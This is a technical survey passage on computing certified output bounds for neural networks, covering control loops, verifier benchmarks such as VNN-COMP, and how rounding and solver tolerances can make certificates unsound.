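Many requirements relate one output to another. For example, a classifier gives the right label if that label's score exceeds every other score. Separate output ranges prove that output 1 exceeds output 2 only if the lowest value of output 1 is above the highest value of output 2. This condition can fail even when output 1 is larger for every input, because the two extremes may come from different inputs.

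Take two inputs between 0 and 1, hidden nodes z₁ = ReLU(x₁) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the outputs

y₁ = 3z₁ + z₂ + 1 and y₂ = 2.5z₁ + 1.5z₂.

The ranges are [1, 5] for y₁ and [0, 4] for y₂. They overlap, so we can't tell from the ranges alone which output is larger. But y₁ is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and y₂ is 4 only when both inputs are 1.

The remedy is to make the difference an output of the network and bound it directly. Here

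y₁ − y₂ = 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 1,

which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference is always positive, so y₁ always exceeds y₂. Most of the two outputs' variation is shared, and it cancels in the subtraction.

In general, suppose the output layer is linear and computes w₁·z + b₁ and w₂·z + b₂ from the last hidden values z. The new output is then

(w₁ − w₂)·z + b₁ − b₂.

Subtracting the weights before computing bounds is essential. If the subtraction is a separate layer, interval arithmetic treats the two output ranges as independent. In the example, it would return [1 − 4, 5 − 0] = [−3, 5], which proves no more than the separate ranges did. CROWN and similar methods combine the weights automatically because they work backwards from the quantity they bound. In MaxSens, the difference should replace the original outputs because the method applies the largest output margin to every output.

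The gain is more typical for the small random network. On the square centred on (0.5, 0.5) with δ = 0.1, subtracting the separate ranges bounds the second output minus the first to within ±0.87 of a central value. Subtracting the weights first narrows this to ±0.52.

For a classifier with ten labels, all nine such differences must be positive. A requirement that output 1 exceed at least one of outputs 2 and 3 is harder to check, because output 1 may exceed output 2 for some inputs and output 3 for the rest, so that neither difference is positive over the whole input set. Dividing the input set into cells can help, since each cell needs only one of the differences to be positive throughout.

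### Following the range through a control loop

A network that controls a machine repeatedly takes the machine's state as input and outputs a command, which changes the next state. A range of possible commands therefore leads to a range of possible states, which are the inputs to the next step. If the command range is overestimated at one step, the input set for the next step is larger than it should be.

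In 2020, Xiang and colleagues described a procedure for controllers that issue a new command at fixed times and hold it in between. For each interval it does the following:

1. Find all measurements that the current set of states could produce.
2. Bound the network's commands over these measurements.
3. Use an existing tool for differential equations to find all states that the machine could reach while holding any of these commands.
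4. Start the next interval from the states possible at the end of this one.

The machine is safe for the whole period if none of the sets from step 3 contains an unsafe state.

This procedure can add a lot of excess even if the bounds on the network are perfect. Suppose a machine has a single number x as its state, and each command u is added to it, so the next state is x + u. The controller is the network

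u = 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1).

For every x ≥ −1, this equals −0.5x, so the controller halves the state at each step. The table compares the true range of the state with the range obtained by bounding the command and then adding those bounds to the whole range of states.

| Step | True range | State and command bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
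| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2 |
| 3 | −0.125 to 0.125 | −3.25 to 2.5 |

The true range shrinks towards zero, while the computed range keeps growing. At the first step, the range of commands, −0.5 to 0.5, is exact. The error comes from adding the command 0.5 to the state 1, although the controller issues that command only at the state −1. Using smaller cells to bound the network's output would not change the table, because the calculation loses the link between state and command after computing that bound.

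### A levitated magnet

Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, studied a loop with no controller. Their network models the machine, a magnet that floats above an electromagnet and can only move up and down. The network predicts the magnet's next position from its previous position and the electromagnet's previous current. It has one hidden layer of eight tanh nodes. They trained it on 2,801 of their 4,001 pairs of current and position and kept the rest for validation and testing.

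The magnet starts between 4 and 5 millimetres above the electromagnet, and the current can take any value from 0.1 to 1.1 amperes at each step. The method divides the possible positions and currents into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's prediction over each cell. The resulting range of positions becomes an input to the next step.

| Cells per step | Total time | Lower limit on position, steps 40 to 50 |
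|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.049 s | still falling, towards 0.6 |
| 400 | 0.474 s | steady at about 0.7 |

The excess was still growing near the end of the period with the coarse cells, but it had roughly leveled off with the fine ones, which took about ten times as much computation. All 200 random simulations stayed inside both ranges, as they must if the bounds are correct.

This loop is an easy test of how excess accumulates. The current does not depend on the position, so bounding the two separately ignores no relationship between them. The state is also a single number, so enclosing it in an interval at each step adds little excess. The bounds would be looser for models that use several past positions, because the method lets those positions vary independently, while consecutive positions of a real magnet are closely related.

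Xiang and colleagues checked a safety requirement for another small model in the same paper, proving that its state never exceeds 16 in 50 steps. They did not check one for the magnet. As with the robotic arm, these ranges describe the model's predictions. Here a prediction error also feeds into later predictions, so a small error at one step doesn't guarantee a small error after fifty.

### A car that follows another

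The 2020 paper by Xiang and colleagues applies the full procedure to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed in response to the car in front. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh nodes. Its inputs are the driver's chosen speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Every 0.2 seconds it outputs an acceleration.

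In the scenario, the car in front brakes hard. Both cars start at a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the distance between them is between 83 and 86. (The paper gives no units, but metres and seconds fit.) The following car must always keep a distance greater than

10 + 1.4 × its own speed.

Xiang and colleagues bounded the controller's output with their simulation-guided method, using 100,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.1, and tracked the cars' motion with a tool called CORA. Over five seconds, or 25 commands, the range of possible distances stayed above the range of required distances, so they concluded that the system is safe for this period. That conclusion depends on their program keeping the cells that the printed bounding algorithm drops.

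This requirement also compares two quantities, the actual distance and a required distance that depends on speed. Comparing their separate ranges worked because the ranges did not overlap. If they had overlapped, it would have been better to bound the actual distance minus the required distance.

The scenario is also an easy test of the controller. According to the paper's equations for the cars, the car in front travels about 126 metres in the five seconds. A following car that held a speed of 30.2 instead of braking would end up about 58 metres behind, and the rule requires only 52.3. That car would break the rule about half a second later. The study therefore shows that the procedure can carry a range through 25 steps without the excess becoming unmanageable, but a proof over this period is weak evidence that the controller brakes well.

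### Keeping the state and the command together

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* criticises earlier methods, including that of Xiang and colleagues, for assuming that the controller could issue its extreme commands at every state. Its method uses CROWN to bound the controller between two linear functions of the measurement, substitutes these into the equation for the next state, and maximises the result over all current states. In the example with x + u, the node is active over the whole starting range, so both functions are −0.5x. The next state is then x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the method returns the exact range from −0.5 to 0.5.

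The basic version requires the machine's next state to be a linear function of its current state and the command, but allows limited noise in both the motion and the measurements. An extension covers polynomial terms. Real machines also limit the commands they accept. Adding two ReLU layers to the end of the network represents this limit exactly, but the linear enclosure has to relax the extra nodes too, which may loosen the bounds.

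Dividing the set of starting states into cells tightens the bounds further if each cell passes through all the steps on its own. This preserves much of the link between state and command, even with crude bounds. In the example, cutting the starting range into ten cells and bounding the state and the command separately within each gives a union of −0.6 to 0.6 after one step, compared with −1.5 to 1.5 without the cells.

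A more selective version adapts the simulation-guided method to loops, with a separate box of simulated states for each time step. It always cuts the cell whose computed states extend furthest beyond these boxes. When time runs out, it adds all unfinished cells to the result, so stopping early loosens the answer but doesn't make it wrong. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* reports that linear bounds and partitioning together reduced the excess by a factor of 5 and the computing time by a factor of 150, compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming.

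In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan extend the approach to machines whose continuous motion follows nonlinear equations. They replace each state variable with its lower and upper limits and derive equations for how fast each limit can move. A single simulation of this doubled system gives a box that contains all reachable states at every moment.

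How fast a variable's upper limit can rise depends only on the states where that variable is at its upper limit. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate u, with the same controller as before. At x = 1 the command is −0.5, so the upper limit falls. Using the largest command over the whole interval, 0.5, would let the limit rise at that rate instead. Jafarpour and colleagues offer three versions that use the restriction to states at the limit to different degrees, and prove that for ReLU controllers each gives boxes at least as tight as the one before. The tightest runs CROWN once per state variable at every time step, and the other two run it only once.

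They also divide the starting states at two levels. CROWN computes linear bounds on the controller for each coarse cell, and the simulations for the finer cells inside it reuse those bounds. This gives some of the benefit of small cells without running CROWN for each one.

Researchers are still studying overestimation in loops of this kind. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the wrapping effect, which is as harmful across time steps as it is across layers.

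All the case studies above cover a limited period. For a machine whose equations do not change with time, checking a single step can sometimes give a guarantee with no time limit. If every state in a set leads to a state in the same set, the machine can never leave it, and the set is called invariant. In the example, the linear bounds show that all states between −1 and 1 lead to states between −0.5 and 0.5, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever. Bounding the state and the command separately gives −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, which is too wide to show this. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness*, from 2025, concerns a related type of set, in which some permitted command can always keep the state inside despite disturbances.

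## How the methods compare in accuracy, time and network size

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own method on their own networks, so the figures are hard to compare. In their 2020 survey, Liu and colleagues tested eight ways of computing node bounds on the same two networks.

### Eight ways of bounding nodes

Both networks had ten hidden layers of 20 nodes. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, and each of the 784 input pixels could change by up to 0.004, about one step of brightness. The other had random weights and a single input between −0.1 and 0.1. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues found the exact range of every node with mixed-integer programs, then divided the width of each computed range by the exact width.

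The table ranks the methods by the observed tightness of their bounds, where 1 is the tightest, and gives their run times. Methods with the same rank gave the same bounds.

| Rank | Method | Time, digits | Time, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear programs | 30.1 s | 2.3 s |
| 1 | Linear programs, starting from zonotope bounds | 22.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 | Zonotopes | 8.7 ms | 0.055 ms |
| 2 | ConvDual | 1.13 ms | 0.253 ms |
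| 3 | Neurify's symbolic bounds | 64.0 s | 24 ms |
| 4 | ReluVal's symbolic bounds | 135 ms | 0.201 ms |
| 5 | Interval arithmetic | 0.097 ms | 0.018 ms |
| 5 | Ai2 with boxes | 0.094 ms | 0.022 ms |

A zonotope is a set whose coordinates share variables, so it keeps some of the dependence between nodes. ConvDual is a form of linear bound propagation that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The symbolic methods carry linear formulas in the inputs forward through the layers.

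On the digit network, the linear programs took about 310,000 times as long as interval arithmetic, which took 97 microseconds. ConvDual took 12 times as long as interval arithmetic. Only the linear programs gave tighter bounds than ConvDual, so ConvDual offered the best compromise between time and accuracy in this test. Most methods gave looser bounds in deeper layers, but Liu and colleagues could not tell whether this was also true of ConvDual, zonotopes and linear programs.

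Starting the linear programs from zonotope bounds cut their running time on the digits by about a quarter without changing the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better starting bounds determined the state of more nodes.

They warn that two networks are too few to show whether the order holds in general. They wrote their code for readability rather than speed, and some of their versions are slower than the originals. For example, they suspect that Neurify took 64 seconds because of how their own program handles polytopes. The run times are therefore a rough guide, and small differences between them mean little.

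MaxSens was not one of the eight methods, but its tight box gives the same bounds as interval arithmetic, so that version would have come last in accuracy and first or nearly first in speed. The original version, which uses one radius per layer, can only give looser bounds.

Later work has also found linear bounds a good substitute for exact ones. Hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to describe sets that need not be convex, require a range for every node. Solving two mixed-integer programs per node gives the exact ranges. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) replaces these programs with CROWN and reports much better scaling with little loss of accuracy. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same replacement, and its final sets remain exact because the node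 ranges only need to be valid.

For tanh networks, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* compares a new semidefinite method with existing tools on 100 random networks. With 16 nodes per layer, α-CROWN's output ranges were on average 7.9 per cent narrower than the semidefinite method's, and 24.5 per cent narrower at six layers. α-CROWN's advantage depended strongly on the shape of the network. CORA, which uses zonotopes, was the fastest, taking at most 0.13 seconds per network.

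### MaxSens on three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also timed complete verification tasks. The first used a toy network with two hidden layers of two nodes each. MaxSens and all 15 other methods proved the property, but MaxSens took 1.98 seconds, while most of the others took less than 0.003 seconds. Most of that time was probably start-up, such as compiling the code, because MaxSens later took only 0.44 seconds on a network with 300 hidden nodes.

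The second task used digit classifiers with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 nodes. Liu and colleagues tested 25 images on each network, with pixel changes of up to 0.02 and up to 0.05. This gave 150 properties, each with a time limit of 2,500 seconds. MaxSens finished quickly but proved very few of the properties that were true. ExactReach, which computes the reachable set exactly, finished none of the 150 within the time limit.

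This result is poor partly because it comes from comparing separate output ranges, which ignores any variation the scores share. Many of the other methods also had the easier task of showing that the correct label's score exceeded only one other score, not all nine.

The third task was the "clear of conflict" property of an ACAS Xu network. Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by fixing three of the five inputs. MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds, although the property is true, because its output box extended beyond the acceptable set. Ai2 and ExactReach, which had to prove the same full property, had not finished after 24 hours.

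The remaining methods checked only whether the first output was always smaller than the last. ConvDual proved this in 0.43 milliseconds, while Reluplex needed 49 minutes. ConvDual's result shows that linear bounds can prove some properties of this network without any search, but not that they would have proved the full property.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verification tools on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track.

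A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total in the main track. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The organisers conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

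The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may have favoured their tool. But Vibecheck, which a separate team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, scored only 3 per cent less. Both tools solved more than 92 per cent of the 3,373 instances.

The next table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on networks of different sizes. Where instances had different time limits, it gives the average.

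| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
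| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Every instance was solved for the largest network, VGG-16, where some of the properties let only a single pixel change. The small transformers had the most unsolved instances, and they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

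The test sets for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the transformers exclude many easy images, those that CROWN or a similar method could already verify, so these figures aren't success rates for ordinary images.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result is weak evidence that ACT was better than α,β-CROWN, because the benchmark contains almost no false properties that could expose a wrong proof. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

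Verification can still take too long even when training has made a network easier to verify. One benchmark used image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks for up to 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, widening the network raised accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the certified share fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent and time-outs rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. Some of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore be due to the verifier running out of time.

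### Tight bounds or more splitting

Two simple tools in the 2026 competition help show how much tight bounds and splitting each contribute. Agate uses interval arithmetic and splits the input set, as Xiang and colleagues' bisection method does. SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits. The table lists the number of properties each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
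|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| Malware classifiers (MalBeWare) | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |
| Taxiing controllers (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |

Splitting was more useful than tight bounds with five inputs and about equally useful with 30. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, Agate proved nothing. This fits the earlier calculation that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

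The last row is an exception. Its networks have only four inputs, but the property compares the controller's output with a linear function of those inputs. Interval arithmetic loses the relationship between the two, as it does when comparing two outputs, which is probably why Agate proved none of these properties.

Agate was also slow when it succeeded. It proved three of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, taking 38 to 97 seconds each. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, proved the same three in about 1.2 seconds each.

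Agate finished last overall with a score of zero, but this result is weak evidence about interval arithmetic. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, which led to hundreds of penalties, but did not affect its proofs. Agate is also an early version, so a more mature program might do better with the same method.

### Where the sensitivity chain survives

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition includes a maximum-sensitivity chain. Taylor Johnson, one of the inventors of MaxSens, works on two of the tools, NNV and n2v. Both rely mainly on star sets, which preserve linear relations between nodes, though n2v also offers boxes.

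Methods that still use this calculation track lower and upper bounds instead of deviations from a centre, which gives the same output ranges. The calculation appears in Agate, in certified training and in control theory. For example, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) models a machine with a network and passes boxes through the network's ReLU layers to enclose the machine's next state.

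### Interval bounds on power grids

Interval arithmetic can also be useful outside neural networks when the calculation has few layers. In *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues applied it to deciding how much each power station should generate. The aim is to maximise the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity supplied minus the cost of generating it. Penalties apply if supply and demand don't balance or if a line is overloaded, including after any one of a list of lines fails.

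Tekeler and colleagues wrote the surplus as a function of generation and demand, using matrix multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs. Generation and demand each have known limits, so bounding the surplus has the same form as bounding a network's output over a box. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound on the surplus that any plan could achieve.

On grids with 3 to 617 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), the mean gap between this bound and the true optimum from Gurobi was below 3.98 per cent for every grid size. The worst gap was 22.56 per cent. The bound is surprisingly tight given that the calculation bounds generation costs and the value of demand separately. It can therefore combine the lowest generation with the highest demand, although a real grid must generate what it consumes.

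| Buses | Average speed-up over Gurobi | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 73 | 11 times | 12 times |
| 617 | 15,070 times | 32,190 times |

The speed-ups come from comparing different tasks, since Gurobi finds the best plan and its value, while interval arithmetic only bounds that value. A powerful graphics processor also sped up the interval calculation.

On larger grids, Gurobi ran into memory limits. Interval arithmetic still worked on a grid with 8,316 buses and 6,289 possible line failures, and took an average of 23.8 seconds per time period. Nobody knows how tight these bounds are, because there is no exact optimum to compare them with.

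Even a loose bound can be useful here. If the upper bound on the surplus is negative, every possible plan loses money, and there is no need to search for the best one. Tekeler and colleagues found at least one period with a negative upper bound in 89 of their 275 test cases.

### Choosing a method

Interval arithmetic takes so little time that it is worth trying first on almost any network. If its range is too wide, the choice of another method depends mainly on the number of inputs, the activation function and the time available. The table lists combinations that researchers have tested, including one for which no tool produced a proof. These results are only a rough guide, because a property that holds by a small margin can take much longer to prove on the same network.

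| Inputs | Depth | Activation | Time | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hidden layer | tanh | Under 1 s | Interval arithmetic with bisection | Xiang and colleagues proved the robotic-arm network safe in 0.27 s |
| 2 | 1 or 6 hidden layers | ReLU | 10 min | Sherlock, for a nearly exact range | Dutta and colleagues bounded six networks in 1.9 s to 9 min 48 s |
| 5 | 6 hidden layers | ReLU | 2 min | Linear bounds or zonotopes, with splitting | Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances at VNN-COMP 2026 |
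| 784 | 10 narrow hidden layers | ReLU | Milliseconds | Linear bounds without splitting | ConvDual took 1.13 ms in the test by Liu and colleagues |
| 784 | 10 narrow hidden layers | ReLU | 30 s | Linear programs for every node | Tightest bounds in the same test |
| 3,072 | 19 or 21 layers | ReLU | 100 s | Linear bounds with splitting, on a graphics processor | α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances at VNN-COMP 2026 |
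| 150,528 | 16 layers | ReLU, max pooling | 20 min | Linear bounds with splitting, on a graphics processor | α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties at VNN-COMP 2026 |
| 2,700 to 12,000 | Several convolutional layers | Sign function | 8 min | Search for counterexamples | α,β-CROWN disproved 36 of 45 traffic-sign properties at VNN-COMP 2026, and no tool proved any |
| Thousands | A few operations | ReLU, absolute value | 24 s | Interval arithmetic | Tekeler and colleagues bounded grids with 8,316 buses |

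## Checking that a certified range can be trusted

A program that implements a sound method can still return a wrong range, because it rounds numbers, relies on solvers and may contain mistakes. The table lists five ways this can happen.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding moves a bound inwards | The range widens when one repeats the calculation with outward rounding | Round lower bounds down and upper bounds up |
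| The solver stops slightly short of the optimum | The safety margin is about as small as the solver's tolerance | Recompute the bound from the dual solution |
| The cells leave a gap | The volumes of the cells add up to less than that of the input set | Round the number of cells up, and let neighbours share an edge |
| The constant M in a mixed-integer program is too small | The node values from an actual run violate the constraints | Take M from sound bounds on each pre-activation |
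| The activation function is not monotone | A node's value in an actual run lies outside its bounds | Evaluate the function at its turning points too |

If the cells leave part of the input interval uncovered, the computed range can be far too narrow. Take the one-node network y = max(0, 10x − 9), and suppose a program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.3 and rounds their number down to three, so that the cells end at 0.9. The output is 0 on all of them, so the program returns [0, 0], although the true range is [0, 1]. Adding up the widths reveals the mistake, because they total 0.9 instead of 1. This check requires cells that don't overlap, since an overlap could make up for the missing width.

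A mixed-integer encoding can be tested similarly by running the network on a few inputs, recording the value of every node, and checking that these values satisfy all the constraints. In the earlier example with M = 1.1, the run at x = 0 gives a pre-activation of −9, which the constraints exclude. Passing the test doesn't prove that M is large enough, because other inputs may give larger values.

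### Rounding

A computer that keeps three significant digits may store an upper bound of 1.004 as 1.00, so an output of 1.003 lies outside the certified range. Outward rounding stores the bound as 1.01 instead.

An alternative is to calculate as usual and then widen the result by a limit on the total rounding error. For a sum of n products, this limit is

γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

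where u is the largest relative error of a single operation. The formula needs a tiny extra term for results near zero, and it assumes that no number becomes too large for the format. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a verifier on this formula. For 784 inputs, γₙ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision (64 bits), 0.00005 in single precision (32 bits) and 0.47 in half precision (16 bits).

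Sources disagree about which verifiers account for their own rounding errors. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, say that CROWN and its successors bound the exact output correctly despite rounding. The particular version and settings in use are therefore worth checking.

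### When the margin is smaller than the solver's tolerance

Linear programming solvers accept small violations of their conditions, often up to about one millionth. This matters when a property holds by a similarly small margin. The bound can be recomputed from the solution to the dual program without trusting the solver.

Suppose the program maximises c·v subject to Av ≤ b, and every variable has known limits. The dual solution y gives each constraint a nonnegative multiplier. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives

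c·v ≤ y·b + (c − Aᵀy)·v.

The first term on the right is the dual value. The second is a remainder, which a solver may ignore if the coefficients are within its tolerance. Replacing each variable in the remainder with whichever of its limits makes the term largest gives a guaranteed bound. This bound holds for any nonnegative multipliers, although poor ones make it loose.

For example, take the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. With the cutting plane, a linear program finds its largest output, 0.5, exactly:

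maximise z₁ − 2z₂ subject to z₁ − 0.5x − 0.5z₂ ≤ 0.5 and x − z₂ ≤ 0,

where z₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and z₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose that outputs must stay below 0.4999998, and that the solver has a tolerance of 0.000001. It stops with the multipliers 0.999999 and 0.4999995 and reports the dual value,

0.5 × 0.999999 = 0.4999995.

This is 0.0000003 below the limit, so the verdict is "safe".

Adding up the two constraints with these multipliers gives 0.999999z₁ − 0.999999z₂ ≤ 0.4999995. The remainder of the objective is 0.000001z₁ − 1.000001z₂, which can be as large as 0.0000015, when z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0. The recomputed bound is therefore

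0.4999995 + 0.0000015 = 0.5000010.

This is above the limit, so the verdict changes to "uncertain". Running the network at x = 0 gives 0.5, which changes the verdict to "unsafe" and shows that the solver's proof was false.

One can also adjust the multipliers before recomputing. Rounding them to 1 and 0.5 leaves a remainder of −z₂, which is never positive, so the bound becomes exactly 0.5.

The recomputation also needs outward rounding. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) gives a general version for minimisation problems. This version subtracts a penalty from the dual value, rounding the value down and the penalty up. The main part of the penalty is the largest coefficient in the remainder times a limit on the sum of the variables' absolute values. Further terms cover rounding errors in the stored data, which were at most 10⁻¹² per entry in the problems studied.

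Some methods set the multipliers without optimizing them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a greedy algorithm that computes them from formulas, and Liu and colleagues show that one fixed choice of multipliers gives the same bounds as the parallel lines described earlier.

For a mixed-integer program, every subproblem the solver discards needs its own check. Solvers may also treat a binary variable as 0 when its value is 0.00001. If M is 1,000,000, a supposedly active node can then output up to 10 more than its pre-activation. This can produce a false counterexample, but running the network on that input can show that it is false.

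### The verified model and the deployed one

These remedies make the range correct for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. But the deployed network rounds its calculations, and its output depends on the number format and the order of operations.

In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, but adding the two ones first gives the exact answer, 2. A verifier that adds the ones first gets the range [2, 2], even with outward rounding, and misses the 0 that the deployed network may compute. Murray's error formula holds for every order of addition. Here it gives 2 ± 8, which covers both results.

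Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could give. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown, interval arithmetic has no such guarantee.

To test this, they built image classifiers that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculations. One had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images together instead of one. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest of three tests of order, but none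 detected it in the hardest or in the precision test. The failure in the hardest order test is possible in principle, but it did not occur in any of the eight environments they tried.

These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary networks are much less sensitive to rounding errors. Murray examined a verifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of soundness. It compares the predicted label's lead in score with a Lipschitz constant times the allowed change to the input. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. After modifying the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, he refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates at the usual radii, up to 7.9 per cent of those issued for a network. The modifications lowered test accuracy by less than two percentage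 points.

His own verifier requires

m − L·δ − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing label. Here m is the score lead that the deployed network computes, L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead and δ is the allowed change in the Euclidean norm. E₁ limits the rounding error at the given input, and E₂ limits it at any other input in the region. A larger Lipschitz constant couldn't replace these terms, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

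The table shows the percentage of test images certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the results to tighten the limits on the rounding error.

| Images | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case limits | Limits tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
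| Letters and digits (EMNIST-Balanced) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The verifier lost no certificates in double precision when it accounted for rounding, but it certified nothing in half precision. The theory does not yet cover fused operations, code specialised for particular hardware, or activation functions that introduce their own rounding, such as tanh. Murray's Python program is unverified, although a computer has checked the theory behind it.

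Quantisation, which stores weights and often node values as whole-number multiples of a step size s, changes the network more than ordinary rounding does. Rounding a node's weights this way can shift its pre-activation by up to s/2 times the sum of the absolute incoming values. One should therefore verify the network with its quantised weights, not the originals. If the deployed network also rounds node values, one can treat that rounding as an extra monotone activation function.

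Preprocessing can change which original inputs the input set covers. Suppose the software scales each pixel to between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25. A change of 2/255 in the scaled pixel then becomes 8/255 at the network's input. If the verifier allows only 2/255 there, it covers a change of half a brightness level instead of two. Adding the preprocessing to the verified model, in this case as one more linear layer, fixes the mismatch.

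### Testing verifiers on known answers

When only one verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct. At the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

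Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The training makes each network misclassify the chosen inputs by a small margin while making it robust against attacks on all other inputs nearby. They kept only counterexamples that several strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from correctly classified inputs, although the allowed changes were 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

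Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all ten false properties when splitting on node states. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 30 false properties on a tanh network and two transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers. Most results on the other networks were correct or inconclusive, so the errors seem to affect particular operations rather than the methods as a whole.

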